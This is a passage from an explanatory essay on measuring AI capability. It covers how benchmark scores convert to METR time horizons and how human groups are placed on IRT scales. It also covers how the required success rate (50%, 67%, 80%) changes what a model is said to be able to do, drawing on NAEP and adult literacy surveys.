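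Many benchmarks report only an overall score, so METR couldn't estimate the slope for them. Instead, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the value from its own software tasks, and calculated which horizon would produce the published score. These results therefore aren't evidence that human time predicts success on those benchmarks, because METR assumed that it does.

### From ECI points to hours

A rule of thumb can convert an ECI score into hours. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index in 2025, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 would then be 4.8 doublings, or a factor of about 28. Multiplying GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes by that factor gives roughly 99 hours, or two and a half work weeks.

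METR has measured several other models on the ECI, which allows a check. The last column starts from GPT-5 and applies the five-point rule.

| Model | ECI | Measured horizon | Horizon by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 3.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| o3 | 147 | 2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 3.6 hours | (starting point) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | about 12 hours | 7 hours |
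| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about a work week | 50 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | – | 99 hours |

The rule is never wrong by much more than a factor of two, and its estimate is close for Astra, which is 19 points above its starting point. But the measured horizons are very uncertain. GPT-5's interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so the estimate of 99 hours for Fable 5.2 could be anywhere from 54 to 223 hours.

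The rate of five points per doubling also depends on METR's choice of tasks. On the first version of the suite, GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's, or 5.1 ECI points per doubling, in line with Epoch's figure. On Time Horizon 1.1, it was 61 times GPT-4's, or 4 points per doubling. At that rate, Fable 5.2's horizon would be nearly six work weeks and Astra's would be more than two. Astra's reported horizon of about one week fits the older rate better, although METR measured it on a newer suite.

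*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compares METR's horizons with general capability scores from an IRT model. For 14 reasoning models, the scores accounted for 97.7% of the variation in the horizons. Such a close fit is unsurprising, because newer models do better on both measures, and any two quantities that rise steadily over time will agree closely. Donahue used the fit to predict a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had tested it. METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours, so its result could do little to confirm or refute the prediction.

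Conversions agree much less well with data from real work. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task their models can complete inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with horizons converted from the same models' ECI scores, all at 80% success. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading model on September 1, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes.

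Some of that gap may come from whose time the companies used to measure the tasks. If OpenAI used the hours of employees who know the code, METR's finding about its own maintainers suggests that the same tasks would take outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long. That would reduce a gap of 33 times to between two and seven times. Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as an objection, could account for more of the gap. If one in ten of the internal tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and with a slope of 0.6 this alone would cut its horizon by more than half. Messier work could plausibly explain the rest.

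## Placing groups of people on the scale, and whether people and models find the same tasks hard

Time horizons compare models with people by how long a task takes, but many readers would rather know whether a model is as good as an average person or an expert. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* argued in 2025 that no existing framework measured AI in a way that was both understandable and useful for policy. The OECD responded with nine scales, each with five levels rising to full human equivalence.

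An index builder can also add people to a scale that already exists. A group of people becomes a new row in the table of results, as if it were one more model. Each of its benchmark scores then points to a place on the scale, by the same formula that places a question on an item map:

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/a

Here p is the group's score, and D and a are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. If the group's scores on different benchmarks imply different positions on the scale, the fit gives a position between them. Readers can then interpret a model's score as "just above a domain expert" without having used any of the reference models.

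### People as test-takers

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed five human groups on Ho and colleagues' raw scale. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81.

| Group | Who they are | Score | When the best models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
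| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Teams or majority votes | 2.97 | – |
| Top performer | Elite performers, such as medal-winning mathematicians | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The domain experts' score equals Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and the skilled generalists come just below Claude 3 Opus. The 95% interval of the forecast for top performers runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it leaves out uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale. That uncertainty must be large, because their position depends on only two results. A top player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on MATH, a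 set of competition problems.

Most of the groups had between two and four results. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, domain experts in the original study scored 81%, and others recruited by OpenAI scored 70%. If GPQA Diamond has a slope of 1, those two results are 0.63 points apart on the scale, more than twice the distance between domain experts and GPT-5.

Some of the human results don't measure quite what the index needs. One of the four results for skilled generalists came from a single computer science PhD student, who scored 40% on MATH. Both human scores on MATH cover problems of every level, but General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered them for the hardest level alone, which makes the people look more able than they were. Skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, less than the 25% they could expect from guessing. One of the two results for the committee of experts is a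 rate of agreement between experts on finance questions rather than a test score.

Problems like these are common. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and concluded that their methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons with models. They provide a checklist for building better baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. A label such as "domain expert" leaves all of this out. By September 2026, the Lab had moved the Olympiad medalist from top performers to domain experts, and a score of 90% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from domain experts to top high-school students.

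One reader of the March study objected that average humans and experts still have jobs, so models can't have passed them. Domenech, a research fellow at the Lab, replied that the comparison covers only closed-ended technical and scientific tasks, on which real experts with limited time had done worse than leading models. This is a fair defense of the results, but the label "domain expert" on a chart of general capability suggests a comparison across a much wider range of work.

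### When the average person outranks the expert

The order in the table depends on which benchmarks the index includes. When the Lab used all 38, average humans came out above both skilled generalists and domain experts. To get the order in the table, the Lab removed eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and VPCT (a visual test on which three volunteers got everything right). One of the eight, WinoGrande, had set the scale's zero, so the Lab used ScienceQA instead.

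A small example with invented numbers shows how the order went wrong. Suppose that models' results give a set of visual puzzles a difficulty of 3 and a science exam a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. Researchers have tested average people only on the puzzles, where they score 90%, and experts only on the exam, where they score 80%. The formula gives

average person: 3 + ln(0.9/0.1) = 5.2

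domain expert: 2 + ln(0.8/0.2) = 3.4

The average person ranks above the expert because the puzzles are hard for models. The average person's score of 5.2 on the scale also implies a score of 96% on the science exam.

Testing average people on the exam would correct the ranking. If they score 30%, the ability that best fits both of their results by least squares is 3.26, slightly below the expert's. But someone with that ability should score 56% on the puzzles and 78% on the exam, which are both far from the actual scores of 90% and 30%.

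Changing the difficulties or slopes wouldn't help. Suppose a model scores 50% on the puzzles and 73% on the exam. Average people do better than the model on the puzzles, which would put their ability above the model's, but worse on the exam, which would put it below. No single number for their ability can meet both conditions if more ability always means a higher expected score.

The Lab ran a similar experiment on the full set of benchmarks. Wherever average people had scored above 90%, it assumed that skilled generalists and experts would score 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human still ranked too high. The Lab blames missing data, since nobody had tested average people on the hard benchmarks. More data would probably fix the order of the human groups, but as the example shows, a single score still wouldn't describe both people and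 models.

This limits what any description of a score can cover. In the example, an item map built from models' results would place the exam at 2.6 and the puzzles at 3.6, using a 65% success rate. An accurate description of the score 3 could be that models there can usually pass the exam questions but not the puzzles, but the opposite is true of average people. If the map also labels a point near 3 "domain expert", readers will assume that a model there can do everything else an expert can, including things that experts could do as children.

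That assumption can be very wrong. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models and three people on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in an image. The people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model, solved nine problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Both models rank far above Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Lab's equivalent of a domain expert, on general capability.

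### How closely the two orders agree

The benchmarks the Lab removed are extreme cases, and their designers made several of them to be easy for people and hard for AI. Studies of ordinary test questions find more agreement between people and models on which questions are hard, but it is often weak.

The most direct comparison uses NAEP's own questions. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, gave 18 open-weight models 549 multiple-choice questions from NAEP's reading, history and economics tests. They compared the probability each model assigned to the right answer with the share of students who chose it. The correlations were generally weak. For some models they were negative on fourth-grade history, meaning those models tended to be more confident in the right answer on questions that students found harder.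 The highest correlations, between 0.32 and 0.56, came from a different set of reading questions, written for intermediate learners of English. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, which is fairly small by today's standards, but within that range larger models didn't match students' difficulties any better.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used far more models. They applied IRT to the answers of more than 4,000 models per benchmark to estimate the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks. They then compared these estimates with signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade and the number of steps in a solution. Most correlations were close to zero. The number of steps correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on the harder problems in MATH. However, a question's grade level or length is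 only a rough guide to how many people would get it right, so the true agreement could be stronger.

Expert ratings of difficulty do somewhat better. *RIDE* (2025) compared ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, with IRT difficulties estimated from 35 models. The rank correlation was 0.34. A second measure in the same comparison implies that, of two problems picked at random, the one rated harder is also harder for models about 62% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance.

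Agreement also varies by subject. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) draws on earlier studies in which models preserved much of the human order of difficulty on some tests and much less on others. Difficulty levels can differ even when the order matches. On a Brazilian school test with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were for students.

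People and models seem to agree most on which tasks are hard when the tasks are of one kind and differ mainly in size. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite addition problems and anagrams, on which models' success falls along the usual IRT curve as the problems get harder for people. Human completion times also predict models' success fairly well on METR's software tasks. An item map for one such field could therefore serve both people and models. This shared order of difficulty no longer holds when a map mixes fields, as every general index does.

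### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026, the Lab replaced its single scale with four, each for a different skill. Every model and human group gets four abilities, C₁ to C₄, and every benchmark has four slopes that determine how much each skill counts:

expected score = g + (1 − g)/(1 + exp(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)))

The floor g allows for guessing. The average person from the earlier example no longer causes a problem, because they can have high ability in the skill the puzzles require and low ability in the skill the exam requires, giving expected scores of exactly 90% on the puzzles and 30% on the exam.

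Two skills can explain any pair of scores on two tests, so researchers need many results per test-taker to show that the skills are real. The Lab had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. That left about six scores to estimate each test-taker's four abilities. When the Lab first fitted the data, repeated runs produced two different sets of skills.

The Lab got all the runs to agree on the skills by adding two assumptions. First, it required some human groups to be at least as able as others on every skill. For example, domain experts had to be at least as able as skilled generalists, and committees at least as able as their members. Second, it nudged its estimates for each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, towards being better than the one before. With these assumptions, the four-skill version predicted scores left out of the fitting better than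 a single scale did, by about 30 standard errors. But the sensible order of the human groups is now partly an assumption, so it can't count as evidence that the method works.

The Lab named the skills after looking at which benchmarks depended on them most. These were its main results at the end of August:

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Where the best models stood |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, level with skilled generalists, below experts |
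| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but nobody had tested recent models |

Every model since 2023 is above the human groups in science, largely because the benchmarks test recall across a whole field. On WMDP Chemistry, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, people with PhDs in chemistry scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The reliance on recall makes the models' lead less impressive than it looks, and few chemists would accept that the 2023 models were better at chemistry than chemists are.

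Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, on average 2.7 units lower in agentic capabilities and 0.7 higher in fluid intelligence. According to these runs, models would soon pass every human group in agentic work but were still below the average human in fluid intelligence. Both placements fit the scores equally well, and the results for the leading models hardly differed between them. The human groups, which were supposed to give the scale its meaning, are therefore among its least certain points.

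### Levels defined by the whole world's population

Romero and colleagues avoid the choice between crowd workers and experts by using everyone. They define a task's level by the share of the world's population, p, that would succeed at it:

level = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which that share falls from one level to the next. If B is 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in 100,000 at level 5. The researchers keep a separate scale for each demand in Zhou and colleagues' rubrics. With B at 10, a model that reaches level 2 in one ability can do what one person in a hundred can do in that ability, whichever benchmark was used to test it.

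Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how one would perform. They started with five sources of real human results, including PISA, TIMSS and a short reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large health study. In one PISA question, students calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% of the 15-year-olds who took it answered correctly. The researchers gave the models the question, the success rate and a description of the students, then asked what share of all people would get it right. If the answer were 8%, the question would be at level 1.1.

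To check this, they asked the models to predict a whole sample's success rate from that of one subgroup, such as women or younger people. On the International Cognitive Ability Resource, a public set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by three to four percentage points on average, compared with about seven for simply assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, where the subgroups were countries, the models mostly did worse than this assumption. Their predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the assumption, and correlated less well with the true rates (0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83).

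The estimates for the whole world are harder to check because nobody knows the right answers, but the language models disagree widely. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates differed from students' actual success rates by an average of 9 points, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore be at least 34 points from each of the others' on average. Cultural distance is another problem. When Romero and colleagues grouped countries by how well the predictions worked, the correlation was 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 in one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

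The researchers then used their estimates to test whether a step on one scale means as much as a step on another. The estimated base was about 32 for task length, 5 for knowledge and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Going from level 2 to level 4 would make success about 1,000 times rarer among people if the task gets harder through length, 26 times rarer through knowledge and only 1.6 times rarer through spatial reasoning. For understanding other minds, higher-level tasks even appeared easier, probably because there were too few of them.

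"Human level" also has an unusual meaning on these scales, because it is based on the world's population, which includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore be easier for a model to match than the level of a sample of healthy, educated adults. They see the choice of population as a convention, like the length of the meter, and researchers can measure any group against it afterwards. That is reasonable if the estimates are right. So far, the estimates are a promising way to use existing human data, but not a replacement for testing more people.

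### Models and people also differ among themselves

Which tasks are hard also differs between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and explained about half of the variance. The second, which was barely distinguishable from noise, was high for models that did well at agentic tasks but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all versions of Claude.

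Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored higher on software engineering than expected from their general ECI. The gap in mathematics was narrowing, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for why a single component does so well. One underlying ability may drive performance on all kinds of tasks, or separate abilities may rise together because developers work on everything their customers want. In the second case, a description of a score holds only while developers keep roughly the same priorities. A company that stopped working on mathematics could produce a model with a score of 174 that fails the mathematics listed at 160.

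People had a similar argument about NAEP almost forty years ago. In *The U.S. National Assessments in Reading*, McLean and Goldstein (1988) attacked NAEP's single reading scale and denied that reading achievement has only one dimension. In *Achievement Measures Made Relevant to Pedagogy*, McLean (1988) argued that achievement depends on the task and its context, so a teacher learns little from a single score. He considered item response models unsuitable for measuring such achievement and preferred portfolios of students' work.

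Researchers who used the theory behind the Lexile Framework, the reading scale mentioned earlier, replied in the same journal. They had studied 3,000 questions from 14 reading tests, including NAEP's, and predicted each question's difficulty from how rare the words in its text were and how much the text demanded of short-term memory. Their predictions correlated with the actual difficulty at 0.93 on average. The researchers concluded that the tests all measured much the same thing, and that the critics had confused what a scale measures with how useful its scores are. They agreed that the scores needed more meaning, and proposed listing real books and newspapers beside them.

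The correlation is high, but it concerns the average difficulty of questions. Two students with the same score could still have different strengths, which was closer to McLean's concern. Studies of individual answers are more relevant to that. Zwick (1986), in *Assessment of the Dimensionality of NAEP Year 15 Reading Data*, applied four statistical methods to the 1984 reading results, and she later concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to treat them as one-dimensional. NCES's *Dimensionality Studies* describes similar work on the 1990 mathematics test, which found that two dimensions would fit better than one but that a single combined scale was good enough.

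AI benchmarks similarly support a single scale for broad comparisons. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Some of this agreement arises because almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, but an index of overall progress needs to capture that difference. Adding people to the index is harder, because a student and a model with equal mathematics scores can differ much more on other tasks than two models usually do.

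Epoch could avoid the problem by marking human groups on the curves for individual benchmarks instead of on the ECI itself. High-school students in the olympiad program behind OTIS Mock AIME averaged 53% on its problems, about the same as models with an ECI of 138 or 139. The best student scored 93%, above GPT-5's 87%. A chart could mark the students' average and top scores on that benchmark's curve, which would compare students with models in competition mathematics without misleading readers about other subjects.

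## How often a test-taker must succeed before it counts as able

A model with an ECI of 150 has an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI. It counts as able to do ARC-AGI if the bar is 65%, but not if the bar is 80%. Every anchor except a bare reference model needs such a bar. The bar determines where an item map places a task on the scale and which task length a time horizon reports. A comparison with experts also needs one if it includes a claim about what experts can do. According to NCES, an item map shows what students at each score can do "in a probabilistic sense". Someone has to choose the probability, because the theory behind the scale doesn't determine it.

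The choice of required success rate matters because the chance of success on a task rises gradually along the scale. Kolstad's *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention* examined the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey, which tested American adults on everyday reading tasks. Even for a task with the steepest slope in the survey, the chance of success rises from almost zero to almost 100% over about 100 points of the 500-point scale.

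### From 80% to 65% to 50%

NAEP originally used a rate of 80%, following a 1982 paper by Bock, Mislevy and Woodson, who called the 80% point of a question its "mastery threshold". ETS cut the rate to 65% after too few mathematics questions reached the top of the scale.

Eugene Johnson, NAEP's technical director, admitted in a 1994 memo that 65% was arbitrary. His defense of it, which Kolstad quotes, relied on the 1992 writing test. Even at 65%, the highest mark on most writing tasks landed well above the scores of nearly all students. At 80%, the second-highest mark would probably have landed there too, and the map would have shown little about good writing. At 50%, students would have counted as able to produce work that they had only an even chance of producing.

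The National Assessment Governing Board had the same trouble when it looked for questions to illustrate the Advanced level. Few qualified at a 65% success rate, so the Board lowered the threshold to 50%, as Kolstad recounts. Loomis notes that the Board also chose 50% for its geography anchor study.

The adult surveys kept the stricter rate for longer. A 1985 survey of young adults included some of NAEP's reading questions and adopted its 80% success rate. The 1992 survey stayed at 80% to make its results comparable with those from 1985, although NAEP had lowered its rate by then. Adults therefore had to meet a higher standard than schoolchildren for an official report to describe them as able to do something. Analysts could instead have made the results comparable by recalculating the 1985 results at NAEP's new rate.

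The 1992 survey sorted adults into five levels. Kolstad calculated where each level would begin if the required success rate changed but the level kept the same kinds of tasks.

| Success rate | Level 5 begins at | Adults in Level 5 | Adults in Levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 375 | 3% | 47% |
| 65% | 345 | 12% | 32% |
| 50% | 320 | 24% | 22% |

The adults and their scores are the same in every row, but the top level contains eight times as many adults when the required success rate is 50% as when it is 80%. Lowering the rate from 80% to 65% moves the boundaries between levels by 23 to 30 points. By comparison, the standard error of the survey's average score for American adults was 0.7 points.

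Later surveys moved to a required success rate of about two-thirds. The OECD switched from 80% to 67% for its survey of adults to match PISA. One of the survey's literacy tasks, "Summer Streets", is at 369 on the scale under the old rate and 350 under the new one.

The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) describes how a committee tested success rates of 50%, 67% and 80% for the 2003 successor to the American survey. Each of 42 panelists, all experts in adult education, was assigned one of the rates. They worked through the questions from easiest to hardest and marked the point beyond which a reader at a given level, such as basic literacy, would no longer succeed often enough. Panelists who fully accounted for the rate should have arrived at the same score with any of the three, because a stricter rate moves the mark to an easier question but also places each question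 higher on the scale. The different rates led to different scores, which suggests that the panelists had a fixed idea of "likely to succeed" and didn't adjust it enough. They also tended to dislike 50%. The committee judged 80% too strict for the survey's purposes and chose 67%.

### Arguments for a high rate

According to the mastery argument, a 50% success rate is too low because most people who hear that someone can do a task expect them to succeed nearly every time. Robert Mislevy, who co-wrote the 1982 paper, later pointed out a paradox in using 50%. We learn the most about a test-taker's ability from a question they have a 50% chance of answering correctly, but that is also the question where knowing their ability helps least in predicting their answer.

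The mastery argument doesn't lead to a specific number. As Kolstad objects, it would justify 70%, 75% or 85% just as well as 80%.

Huynh Huynh, a psychometrician, offered a more precise argument in 1998. In IRT, an item's information measures how much an answer to it narrows down the test-taker's ability. For an item with slope a and success rate p,

information = a²p(1 − p)

which is largest at 50%. Huynh split this into a part that comes from correct answers and a part that comes from wrong ones. Correct answers occur with probability p, so their part is

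a²p²(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p, a²(2p − 3p²), is zero at p = 2/3, so a correct answer is most informative where two-thirds of test-takers succeed. The National Research Council reports that the inventors of the panel method it used cite this result in favor of 67%, and add that people can easily picture two out of three.

The result only weakly supports 67%, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. The information from correct answers is 0.148a² at two-thirds, 0.128a² at 80% and 0.125a² at 50%. The result also depends on counting correct answers alone. The information from wrong answers is largest at one-third, so the same reasoning would support choosing 33% to describe what people can't do.

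### Kolstad's case for 50%

A high required success rate means that fewer people are credited with a task they then fail, but more people get no credit for a task they can often do. In Kolstad's example, the 1992 survey used an 80% rate and placed one reading task at 317. Nearly half of American adults answered it correctly, but only a quarter scored above 317. Someone who read the map literally would have to conclude that the adults who scored lower and still answered correctly did so by accident.

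His second objection concerns slopes. The gap between two of his hypothetical questions, discussed earlier, grows from 30 points at a 50% success rate to 53 points at 65% and just over 80 points at 80%, because one has a much shallower slope. A shallow slope means that success depends heavily on things other than the ability the test measures, so such a question should count for less in describing the scale. Requiring a high success rate instead moves it towards the top of the scale, where it seems to indicate exceptional ability.

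Raising the rate is also equivalent to lowering everyone's score. Adding x points to an item's difficulty, D, has the same effect on expected success as taking x points off the test-taker's ability, C:

C − (D + x) = (C − x) − D

On one of the 1992 survey's scales, raising the required success rate from 50% to 65% was like subtracting about 17 points from every adult's score. Kolstad doubts that any audience would accept such a deduction if a testing agency made it openly.

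Kolstad responds to the mastery argument by pointing out that a score sums up many answers. A reader who scores 243 despite failing a task with a difficulty of 241 must have made up for it elsewhere, typically by succeeding at something harder. In Kolstad's view, this reader has mastered reading up to that level and has merely missed one example of it. This defense works well for a survey, which uses its tasks only as samples of a broader skill. It is much less help to an employer who needs one particular task done, because solving a harder geometry problem doesn't make up for getting an invoice wrong.

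Requiring a 50% chance of success also places tasks on the scale more precisely than requiring a higher one. The National Research Council examined a task from the 1992 survey in which people write a letter about an error on a credit card bill. The task's position is 246 with a 50% criterion, 264 with 67% and 280 with 80%. The margin of uncertainty grows from three points to four and then five, and the council warns that it becomes very large at 90% or more. The curve relating ability to the chance of success flattens near the top, so a small error in the curve moves the 95% point a long way.

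### WeirdML and ARC-AGI at different rates

The slopes of AI benchmarks differ enough that the choice of success rate can change which of two benchmarks is harder. Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The item-map formula puts the 80% point for WeirdML at 145.4 + 1.386/0.08 = 162.7. The same formula gives the other entries.

| Expected score | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
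|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128 | 139 |
| 50% | 145 | 145 |
| 65% | 153 | 148 |
| 80% | 163 | 152 |
| 99% | 203 | 167 |

WeirdML looks easier than ARC-AGI if the threshold for success is 20%, but harder if it is 80%. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the best models would reach 80% on WeirdML about 15 months after reaching 50%, compared with less than six months on ARC-AGI. Claude Fable 5.2 has an ECI score of 174, which is above the score that corresponds to 99% on ARC-AGI but 29 points below the one for WeirdML. Gaining those 29 points would take about two years at the same pace.

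The higher rows of the table are also more reliable than the bottom one. Epoch's published slope of 0.08 is rounded, so the actual value could be anywhere from 0.075 to 0.085. This doesn't affect the score at 50%, but it leaves a range of about two points at 80% and seven points at 99%.

These percentages are expected scores on a whole benchmark, not chances of success on each task, so WeirdML's shallow slope may reflect only a wide mix of easy and hard tasks. This makes Kolstad's objection to shallow slopes weaker here.

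### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A time horizon shrinks as the required success rate goes up. On METR's curve, where h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and b is the slope,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b(log₂ h − log₂ t)

At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.386, and t is the 80% horizon. Dividing by b and undoing the logarithms gives

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(1.386/b)

With METR's average slope of 0.6, the ratio is 5. It falls to 2.6 at a slope of 1 and rises to 11 at a slope of 0.4.

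The same curve gives horizons at even stricter success rates. If GPT-5 has a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes becomes 43 minutes at 80%, 7 minutes at 95% and about one minute at 99%. The last two figures are not reliable estimates, because a few broken tasks or scoring errors would be enough to change them completely. But they show that a 50% horizon of several hours implies little about work that has to be right nearly every time.

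METR publishes horizons at both 50% and 80%, and the two can favor different models. These are its estimates for two models from late 2025:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 5.1 |

The ratios imply slopes of about 0.4 for Opus 4.5 and 0.6 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR explained that Opus 4.5 had done relatively well on the longer tasks, which flattens its curve. The five-minute difference at 80% is well within the measurement error, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the more reliable model. But a buyer who looked only at the 50% horizons would have expected Opus 4.5 to handle much longer tasks, an advantage it doesn't have at 80%.

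If slopes stay the same, 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons. A fivefold gap between them equals 2.3 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as The Information reported, a model's 80% horizon would reach a given length about eight months after the leading model's 50% horizon did.

### Unable or unreliable

A student usually meets a NAEP question only once, so a success rate of 65% could mean that each student at that score would succeed 65 times in 100, or that 65 in 100 students would always succeed and the rest never would. Testers can distinguish these two cases for models by running the same question repeatedly.

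*EarthRecord* (2026) gives results for AI agents that used satellite images to answer 226 questions about land change, with three runs per question. Four of the 12 models are shown here, with the average score calculated from the counts.

| Model | Average score | Right in all three runs | Right in one or two | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 174 | 18 | 34 |
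| DeepSeek Flash | 81% | 154 | 49 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 42 | 100 | 84 |

Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 13 questions, answering them correctly on some runs but not others, and failed 20 all three times. If it had an 89% chance of answering each question correctly, it would have had mixed results on about 67 and would almost never have failed one all three times. Most of its failures therefore come from particular questions it can't answer, and running it again would seldom help. Luna is much less consistent, with mixed results on 100 questions.

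Astra and DeepSeek Flash have the same average but suit different uses. Astra was right in all three runs on 77% of the questions, compared with 68% for DeepSeek Flash, so it is the better choice for someone who will act on the first answer. DeepSeek Flash was right at least once on 90% of the questions, compared with 85% for Astra. Someone who can recognize a correct answer would do better to run DeepSeek Flash three times.

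A success rate of 80% on an item map could mean that an AI model solves 80% of the tasks every time or that it solves each task in 80% of its runs. An entry could therefore give both the share of tasks the model solves at least once in several runs and the share it solves every time.

Models with high average scores can also be inconsistent on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that people find straightforward, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and they got at least one of four tries right in every family. When all four had to be right, these models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

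Random failures alone would explain much of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time if its failures are random. Together with the perfect record on at least one try per family, this suggests that the leading models fail these questions mostly because they are unreliable. But visual perception accounts for 73% of all the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

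Some of the other models were far less consistent. For the worst of the 18, the gap between succeeding at least once in a family and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because failing them would be surprising, so the results are little evidence of how often models fail at everyday requests. They do show that a single-try score in the high nineties is compatible with very different levels of dependability.

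### Matching the rate to the use

An item map meant to warn of danger should use a low success rate. Someone using a model to break into a computer system can try again after a failure and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89%. If the map placed the task at the score where a model succeeds 80% of the time, or even 50%, the warning would come too late.

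Kolstad reaches a similar conclusion about people. If adults must have an 80% success rate on a task for us to be highly confident that they can do it, their rate should have to be about 20% for us to be highly confident that they can't. With the 80% cutoff, a fifth of American adults are in the lowest literacy level. With the 20% cutoff, only 5% are, which is close to the 4% who answered none of the survey's prose tasks correctly. The remaining 15% succeed at that level's tasks only some of the time, so it would be wrong to describe them as either able or unable.

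Showing that a model can't do something also takes many attempts. Deep Think failed an Olympiad problem ten times in a row, but at the usual 95% confidence level that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

Unsupervised work calls for a high success rate. The National Research Council argues this for licensing exams, because the public must be able to trust anyone who passes. It also expects that people in health care would want at least the 80% standard for reading tasks, given the harm that misread instructions can cause. For a model whose work nobody checks, even 80% is often far too low. At 97%, a model handling customer requests still gets 30 in every thousand wrong.

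Estimating very high success rates, such as 99%, from a fitted curve is risky because the curve is least certain there. It is better to measure them directly with repeated runs. A model has to succeed about 300 times in a row on a representative set of tasks before a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 99%.

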